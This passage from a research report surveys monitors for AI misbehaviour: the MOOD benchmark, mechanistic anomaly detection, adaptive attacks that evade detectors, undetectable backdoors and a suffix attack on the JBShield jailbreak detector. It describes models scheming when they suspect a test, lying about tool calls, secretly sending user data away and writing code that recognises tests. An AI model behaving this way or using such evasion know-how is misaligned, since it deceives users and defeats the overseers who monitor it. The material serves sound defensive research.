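Feng and colleagues built MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to answer that question. Existing guard models were trained on so many kinds of unsafe conversation that it is hard to find one that is new to them. MOOD therefore comes with a training set that leaves out certain known failures. Researchers train their own monitors on this set, starting from a model that has had only general pre-training, and then test the monitors on the omitted failures.

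The training set for guard models contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from a public collection, a language model wrote answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model scored the harm. A further 533,620 examples teach general instruction-following. MOOD then tests seven kinds of failure. In the first four, the prompts differ from those in training:

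- **Jailbreaks** (583 conversations).
- **Lying about tools** (1,458). The assistant pretends that a missing tool exists or that a failed call succeeded.
- **Hidden tool use** (1,488). The assistant secretly takes actions such as sending a user's data to a third party.
- **Insecure code** (1,998). The assistant answers a programming question with code that has a security flaw.

In the other three, the prompts are of a familiar kind but the responses are new:

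- **Scheming** (1,006). The assistant's reasoning shows that it suspects a test, and it changes its behaviour to pursue a harmful long-term plan.
- **Extreme sycophancy** (2,203). The assistant flatters the user and endorses false or dangerous beliefs.
- **Controlling** (1,499). The assistant subtly tries to direct the user's life.

A language model checked samples of the training data for these failures. It usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes.

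#### Four kinds of detector

Feng and colleagues compared four ways to detect unfamiliar conversations:

1. An ensemble of five guard models, which uses the highest of their scores. If the models disagree about an unfamiliar conversation, at least one may rate it unsafe.
2. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. For $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, it is $\exp\!\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_t\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\big)$. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The model used for this learned to predict safe training conversations.
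3. The Mahalanobis distance from the representations of safe training conversations, read at the last token of the guard model's final hidden layer.
4. A model trained only to follow instructions, which states how certain it is that a conversation meets a written set of principles.

They add perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance or stated uncertainty to the guard model's score:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

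The weight $\lambda$ is the largest value that does not reduce the number of familiar unsafe conversations caught. Choosing it uses no examples of the seven new failures. The threshold is then set so that the combined score flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

#### Recall by type of failure

The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught (the recall) by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B.

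| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
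| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The headline rise in recall, from 39% to 45%, comes from the last row, an average that includes familiar unsafe conversations. The guard model catches most of those by itself. For the seven new failures alone, adding both detectors raises recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. This gain of about eight percentage points is slightly larger than the headline gain of six, but the combined monitor still misses about three in five of the new failures.

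The gains are also uneven. The combined monitor catches 24 percentage points more jailbreaks than the guard model alone, but every method in the table catches less than 10% of the conversations with tool deception or insecure code. An answer with a subtle security flaw looks much like any other answer with code, and a lie about a failed tool call may take up one sentence of a long conversation. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it dilutes such a brief anomaly, as Google DeepMind's linear probe does. It detects sycophantic answers more easily because flattery affects many of their words.

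Feng and colleagues plotted the representations of a larger guard model, Qwen2.5 32B, in two dimensions to see what the Mahalanobis distance was responding to. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and sycophantic and controlling answers also fell near it. Tool deception and insecure code lay further from the line and had the largest relative gains from adding the distance. These relative gains are misleading because the guard model alone caught almost none of those failures. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

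The other two detectors did worse. The five guard models in the ensemble gave very similar scores, and the ensemble's average recall over all eight sets was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard model. Adding the instruction-following model's stated uncertainty to the guard model raised the average to 41.2%. Without a guard model, five of the six instruction-following models caught nothing at the 1% false-alarm rate when asked to score how well a conversation met the principles. They occasionally gave safe conversations very bad scores, which forced the threshold to an extreme value.

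#### Larger models and more varied training data

A small monitor with anomaly detectors can match a much larger one without them. A Qwen2.5 guard model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 36.7% across all eight sets when combined with both detectors, while the 32-billion version had 36.0% without them. Recall rose with size in the Qwen family. In the Gemma family, recall with both detectors fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion, possibly because the largest model needed different training settings.

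More varied safety training might make anomaly detectors unnecessary. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the seven failures to the guard model's training data and measuring recall on the others. The new failures partly resemble each other, so recall was likely to improve somewhat even if variety itself didn't help. They therefore compared one guard model trained on all six failures not being tested with a group of guard models each trained on one of the six, and counted a conversation as caught by the group if any model in it flagged the conversation.

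With Gemma 2 2B, training on all six together raised recall on scheming from 36% to 70% and on hidden tool use from 8% to 23%. But recall fell from 46% to 44% on jailbreaks and from 17% to 8% on lying about tools. Varied training data are valuable, but they do not reliably prepare a guard model for failures it has never seen.

#### False alarms on Swahili

MOOD also includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, which test how a monitor treats inputs that are unfamiliar but safe. At the threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model flagged none of the Swahili ones. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The Mahalanobis distance improved recall more than any other single addition, but it would have made the monitor unusable for Swahili speakers.

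Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. The false-alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

A small addition can have a large effect because the training data vary little in the direction that separates Swahili from English. Suppose 40,000 training conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, and Swahili conversations lie 200 units away. Their squared distance in that direction is $200^2=40{,}000$. If 20 of the training conversations are in Swahili, they add about $0.0005\times200^2=20$ to the variance, and the squared distance of a new Swahili conversation falls to about $40{,}000/21\approx1{,}900$. Guo and colleagues saw this sensitivity to a few outliers as a defect, but it is useful here.

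The repair works only for harmless novelty that someone has noticed. Many other languages, dialects and specialised topics could cause the same problem, and each would need its own examples. The repair also makes harmful conversations in Swahili look less unusual, leaving the guard model to catch them. MOOD can't be used to test this because it has no harmful Swahili conversations. If real failures are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 7.6% would mean that nearly all alarms on Swahili speakers' conversations are false.

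### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model can also produce a normal-looking answer for an unusual reason. For example, a program may pass its tests because the model solved the problem, or because the model wrote code that recognises the tests. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, tries to distinguish such cases by the internal activity that produced the answer. The operator fits a detector to the model's activity on trusted examples, where people can check that the model is behaving properly. If the detector flags a later example, the model may have reached its answer by a different process, even if nobody understands either process in detail.

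In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and text sentiment. The detector learned only from Alice's easier questions, then had to tell Alice's prompts from Bob's on harder ones.

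#### The confound from names

An early version of this test was too easy. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues replaced each name with a group of 16. The trusted data used four names from Alice's group, and the test used 12 other names from each group, so every name in the test was new to the detector. With Mistral and a Mahalanobis detector, this change improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other tasks.

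The change may not fully remove the confound. The models had to learn which names belonged to which mode, so they could represent the two groups of names differently before using either rule. The detectors worked about as well when both modes gave the same answer as when the answers differed. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.828 when the answers agreed and 0.790 when they differed. A detector of unusual reasoning should produce this result, but a detector that responded to the group of names could produce it too.

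#### Results by model and task

Averaged over the tasks, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, reached 0.85 and 0.76. Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution, which estimates how much altering parts of the model's activity would change the answer. Attribution with the local outlier factor scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.73 on Llama.

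The best detector used unlabelled test examples as well as trusted ones. It is a variant of the score in SPECTRE, the method for finding poisoned data, and finds directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. It reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. However, an operator can use it only after collecting a batch of examples from the new setting, some of which may already have caused harm.

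The table gives the average AUROC of the detectors on each task. A dash marks cases where the model did not properly learn to answer in two modes, so there was no anomalous behaviour to detect.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | – | 0.89 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
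| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | – |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | – |
| Science questions | 0.52 | – |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic in both models. On other tasks it ranged from good to no better than guessing, and a detector that worked on city populations in Mistral could be useless on the same task in Llama. Two models are too few to tell whether detection gets harder as models become more capable.

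#### Why no detector worked everywhere

Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the two modes lay in the representations:

$$\frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the means of the two modes and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the examples. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In a layer with 4,096 features of equal variance, two modes that lie four standard deviations apart in a single direction have a ratio of only $16/4{,}096\approx0.004$. A distance over all directions would mostly miss such a difference.

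Changing the score did little to solve this. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and at 0.99 with those of a method that counts features never active on trusted data. The detectors therefore tended to fail on the same tasks. Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did slightly better than chance where the representations gave no signal. But simply combining it with the representations did not improve the results.

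Weak differences in behaviour explain some of the failures. The detectors generally did poorly on Llama in tasks where changing the name had little effect on its answers. This does not explain the result for sentiment, where changing the name strongly affected the answers but the detectors still did little better than chance.

Among the science questions, more than 99% of the easy ones used as trusted data had the answer "true", while more than 99% of the hard test questions had the answer "false". Even a correct "false" was therefore rare in the trusted data, which may be why Alice's answers looked about as anomalous as Bob's.

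## What remains when the attacker knows the detector

Most of the results so far come from attacks not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for harmful inputs that it scores as normal, and a high AUROC on older attacks is little evidence of how hard those inputs are to find.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of knowledge:

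- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its owner trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the parameters. For a Mahalanobis detector, these are the class means, the covariance matrix and the threshold.

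An adaptive attacker may have limited or perfect knowledge of the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of how it works. The only restriction is the threat model, which defines what the attacker may know and change. If the defender then modifies the detector, it has to be tested again with a new attack that takes the modification into account.

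Keeping the parameters secret gives limited protection. Adversarial images made for one network often fool another trained separately, so an attacker who lacks the parameters can develop the images on a substitute network.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. A user who sends images or prompts controls only the input. Someone who contributes training data can add poisoned examples, and a company that trains a model for a client controls the data, the training procedure and the weights.

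### Why past attacks are a poor test

Let $A$ be the set of harmful inputs that the attacker can produce. A detector with score $S$ and threshold $\lambda$ is secure against that attacker only if

$$\min_{x\in A} S(x)\ge\lambda ,$$

so that no input is both harmful and scored as normal. Detection rates and AUROCs are averages over a test set, but security depends on this minimum. A detector that catches 999 of 1,000 known attacks has a detection rate of 99.9%, and an attacker who finds the remaining one can use it again and again. The known attacks are also an unrepresentative sample of $A$, because their designers had no reason to keep the anomaly score low.

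Low-scoring harmful inputs probably exist. The ResNet-18 from the beginning of this report turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features, so an attacker who wants an image to have a particular representation must meet 512 conditions by adjusting 3,072 numbers, which leaves a lot of freedom. This count doesn't prove that a solution exists close to a given photograph, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that many detectors accept altered images whose internal representations match those of a normal image from another class.

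### Image detectors and informed attackers

Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than reported even against attackers who were unaware of them, because the new tests used a stronger attack. Against attackers who knew everything about the detector, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

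One of the ten is closely related to the distance scores in this report. It estimates how densely the training examples of the predicted class surround the input's representation in the last hidden layer. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it forced an informed attacker to make larger changes. The average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing. An attacker who knew only the method, and estimated the density from a separate 5% of the training data, did equally well.

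On CIFAR-10, the same detector failed even against an attacker who did not know about it. In 80% of cases, the altered image lay in a denser region than the original. This may be because an attack that pushes an image firmly into another class also pushes it towards the middle of that class's cluster.

Detectors that use a second neural network to recognise attacks did worse. On MNIST, one of these caught 98% of attacks designed without regard to it. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to fool the detector too, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger than with no detector.

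The detector that was hardest to evade ran the network about 30 times, each time with different units switched off at random, and flagged inputs whose predictions varied. It caught 60% of the attacks in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. They traced this to a flaw in how they had set up the attack, and a corrected version succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, evading the detector required changes about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

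By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, using only well-known tools. They concluded that the problem lay in how researchers tested. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

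A good test should attack the complete defence and keep the attack as simple as possible, because failures of a simple attack are easier to diagnose. The attack should optimise a quantity that corresponds to success, since otherwise even a perfect search can fail. Testers should also try more than one search method.

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate the work of adapting an attack to a defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly contradicts this. It describes a tool that adapts attacks to a given defence, and reports results on 24 defences. On ten of the models, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the standard automatic test. But a defence that does well against an automatic attack can still be weaker than it appears. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"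 Defense* (2024), AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52% of CIFAR-100 images, while an attack tailored to the defence succeeded on more than 85%. That defence was a hardened classifier rather than a detector, but automatic tests can mislead for detectors too.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that there is still no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, has held up in tests where the attack is adapted to the defence, but it scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of change it wasn't trained on. Methods with mathematical guarantees usually cover only changes so small that an attacker can make larger ones without people noticing.

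### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting altered images and classifying them correctly are equivalent tasks, ignoring computation and a factor of two in the size of the change. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it seemed easier.

The proof treats a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust for a normal image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything:

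1. Run the detector on the image $\hat x$, which someone may have altered. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use that image's label. If there is none, guess.

This classifier is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Suppose $\hat x$ is an altered version of $x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. The search in step 2 will find something, because $x$ itself lies within its range and the detector accepts $x$. It may find a different image $x'$, but then

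$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon ,$$

so $x'$ is close enough to $x$ for the robust detector's label to be correct. For example, a detector that copes with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel yields a classifier that copes with changes of up to 4. Error-correcting codes work in the same way: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

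Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every image within $\epsilon/2$ of one it labels differently.

The result helps check claims about detectors, because researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly. Tramèr calculated what each of 14 published detectors implied about classification. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of normal images, missed 19% of attacks and wrongly flagged 20% of normal images. Even if these errors never overlap, it handles at least $100-5-19-20=56\%$ of images robustly. The best classifier known at the time handled only 10% robustly at half the distance.

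In 12 of the 14 cases, the detector's results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For example, the results of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images implied a robust accuracy of at least 81%, compared with 59% for the best classifier at half the distance. None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

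Methods with mathematical guarantees fit the theory much better. One detector was guaranteed to handle 37% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 8 brightness levels, close to the 39% that a classifier was guaranteed to handle at a distance of 4.

#### The computing cost

The search in step 2 would take far too much computation to carry out, because it covers every possible image in a region with thousands of dimensions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector without a fast, robust classifier, so a claim of robust detection that seems too good could still be true.

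Tramèr considers this unlikely because robust classifiers currently seem to be limited mainly by a shortage of training data, and the construction needs no data beyond what the detector used. Adversarial training can make a network classify all of its attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly, so the network apparently has enough computing power, but its robustness does not fully carry over to new images. This evidence concerns current methods and does not prove the point, so the reduction is best used as a warning sign.

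The theorem is also limited to small changes to a normal input, with size measured by a proper distance. It does not cover stickers placed on part of an image, because the usual measure of their size violates the inequality used in the proof. It also does not apply to unfamiliar inputs that arrive by accident, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier, because nobody is searching for the ones that score lowest.

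### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Qi and colleagues hid poisoned examples from methods such as activation clustering while controlling only a small part of the training data, and the backdoor still worked.

An attacker who trains the whole model can do more. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few minor details of the application.

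They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time does not grow too quickly with the size of the model. They proved different results depending on how much the inspector can see.

| What the inspector sees | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
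| Only the model's answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| All the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights, followed by a cosine function | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids (lattices) are hard |
| All the weights and training data | Similar networks that set negative numbers to zero | Finding certain faint patterns in random data is hard |

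The result in the first row applies to every classifier, but someone who can read the weights might notice the added mechanism. The other two results hold even when someone can read the weights. In those cases, the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers.

This defeats spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which look for directions with unusual variance. In the lattice-based version, the random weights look like ordinary Gaussian noise except along one secret direction, where their values bunch around regularly spaced points. The bunching leaves the variance almost unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient method for finding the pattern, spectral or otherwise, would also solve a lattice problem that modern cryptography assumes is hard.

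These guarantees cover much simpler networks than those in practical use. The hidden weights are fixed once drawn, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights in every layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice-based version of the backdoor also gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find changes at least as powerful as those the key provides.

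Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectability to a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. In these networks, tampered and untampered models are so similar statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The models become more similar as the first layer compresses the input more.

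Their backdoor is particularly relevant to distance scores because its owner can change an input substantially and still get almost the same output from the network. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original in the network's representation than a picture of another boot was. A detector that measures distance in that representation would give the altered picture nearly the same score as the original. Finding such pairs without the key is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

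#### What the proofs leave open

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems are about recognising a tampered model, and do not rule out recognising a triggered input when it arrives. According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Christiano and colleagues studied that problem in 2025 and found that a defender can efficiently flag the triggers if the class of models is efficiently learnable from examples. They also found that no efficient defence works in general if the attacker can choose any program of moderate size and strong methods for scrambling programs exist.

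Kaneko shows that an attacker who can only poison labels is in a weaker position. The backdoor works only if the training procedure learns the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples of both as the attack used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

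Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of numbers and a secret rule that decided which ones were triggers. With a simple rule and 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the rule with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's models recovered it with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.93, where guessing would give 0.5. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at about 0.5. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, gave similar results, with accuracies of 0.79 to 0.90 for the attacker and 0.80 to 0.88 for the defender.

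This result is of little use to a defender who has not yet seen a trigger, which is the situation clustering methods are meant for. It assumes that the defender has the model's weights and a representative set of labelled triggers, and that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs that later set off the backdoor. Kaneko notes that the triggers can be hard to obtain. The result is still encouraging for investigations after an incident, when examples may be available.

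An operator can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This removes the effect of any change the attacker makes to the input that is small compared with the noise. It fails if the attacker can make larger changes without anyone noticing, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. A client worried about tampered random numbers could supply the numbers and demand a proof that the company used them, though such proofs take a lot of computation.

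### Language models: breaking JBShield

Attacks tailored to the detector have also evaded several detectors that read a language model's hidden states, including some based on the Mahalanobis distance. Such adaptive attacks work against other defences too. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), as summarised in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), they succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve published defences.

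*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examines one detector, JBShield, in detail. JBShield computes two scores from a prompt's hidden states, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers had tested it against an adaptive attack on Llama 3 8B and reported a 0% attack success rate.

Derya and Sunar designed a new adaptive attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request. An attempt succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer and JBShield did not flag the prompt. Across five settings, the success rate averaged 46.2% and reached 53.4% at its highest. These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate string. About 43% of all 500 attempts succeeded.

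JBShield's main weakness is that it raises an alarm only when both signals are present, so an attacker has to suppress only one. Recalibrating it with different numbers of examples did not help, and the attack's success rate stayed between 44% and 64%. With JBShield's second component, which adjusts the model's hidden states to make it refuse, the attack still succeeded 24% to 31% of the time.

#### Representation Trajectory Verification

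Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). Like *HiddenDetect*, it measures how far hidden states point in a direction associated with refusal, but it does so at three layers and for each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers per prompt. RTV fits one Gaussian to the numbers from 100 harmless prompts and another to those from 100 openly harmful ones, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Its anomaly score is the smaller of the two Mahalanobis distances,

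$$S(x)=\min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\,d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big).$$

An openly harmful request thus counts as normal, and RTV relies on the model to refuse it. A jailbreak stands out because its refusal signal is weak in one layer and partly returns in a later one, a pattern that neither kind of normal prompt shows. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal prompts, it caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had broken JBShield. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 81% of them.

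The more important test used two new attacks designed with full knowledge of RTV. The better one succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed, on average, 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. The model complied in about 95% of attempts, so evading RTV was the difficult part. Derya and Sunar attribute this to conflicting goals. The attacker has to weaken the refusal signal to get an answer, but to evade RTV also has to reproduce the pattern that signal shows in harmless prompts.

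#### How much the 7% proves

The explanation is plausible. If a detector reads the same features that an attack must change to work, the attacker cannot simply set them to normal values. A distance score on raw hidden states lacks this protection. Reading those features seems a better basis for robustness than reading many features, since attackers have already evaded Mahalanobis detectors that use thousands of dimensions.

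The 7% is only weak evidence of how well RTV would hold up in use. It comes from the more successful of two attacks, both designed by the people who built the detector. With only 100 requests, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. All the tests used one model with 8 billion parameters.

The search budget may also matter. Attempts could take up to 600 steps and averaged 515, so most probably reached the limit. Successful attempts averaged only 181 steps, which suggests that a larger budget would add few successes, but Derya and Sunar did not test this.

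RTV also misses many jailbreaks written without knowledge of the detector. It caught 58% of prompts from PAIR, a method that produces fluent jailbreaks, and 72% of those from AutoDAN. JBShield caught 77% and 97%, though it was calibrated on examples of each kind of attack. The adaptive tests covered only added strings of characters, so it is unknown how well RTV would detect fluent prompts written to evade it. The 7% therefore applies to one type of attack, and an informed attacker might succeed more often with another.

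*Beyond Pattern Matching* suggests relying on signals that attackers cannot easily manipulate, such as where a text came from or whether several models disagree about it. A text's origin is a strong signal because it does not depend on the wording. Disagreement between models is less secure, since attacks that work on one model often work on others.

### A checklist for claims of robustness

These questions help to judge whether a detector is likely to withstand an informed attacker:

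1. What may the attacker know and change? A test in which the attacker is unaware of the detector measures only how well it catches existing attacks.
2. Did the testers design the attack for this detector, after its final modification? The attack should target the whole system, including the threshold and any second check.
3. Does the attack work when the detector is switched off? *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends reporting the attack's success and checking that it respects the agreed limits on changes to the input. Otherwise, a weak attack can make a detector look strong.
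4. Do the results count the best attack for each input? Suppose three attacks each succeed on a different 20% of inputs. Their average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who can try all three succeeds on 60%.
5. Does the success rate level off as the attacker spends more effort? If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final figure is not a limit.
6. How many normal inputs does the detector flag at the threshold used in the test? Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.
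7. What would the claim imply about classification? For small changes to images, Tramèr's reduction converts it into the accuracy of a classifier at half the distance. If that would beat every known classifier, the likeliest explanation is a weak attack.
8. Does the result hold on difficult data and on more than one model? The density detector that helped on handwritten digits was useless on CIFAR-10.
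9. Have other people attacked the detector, and can they get the code? Seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined had no public code, so they had to rebuild them first.
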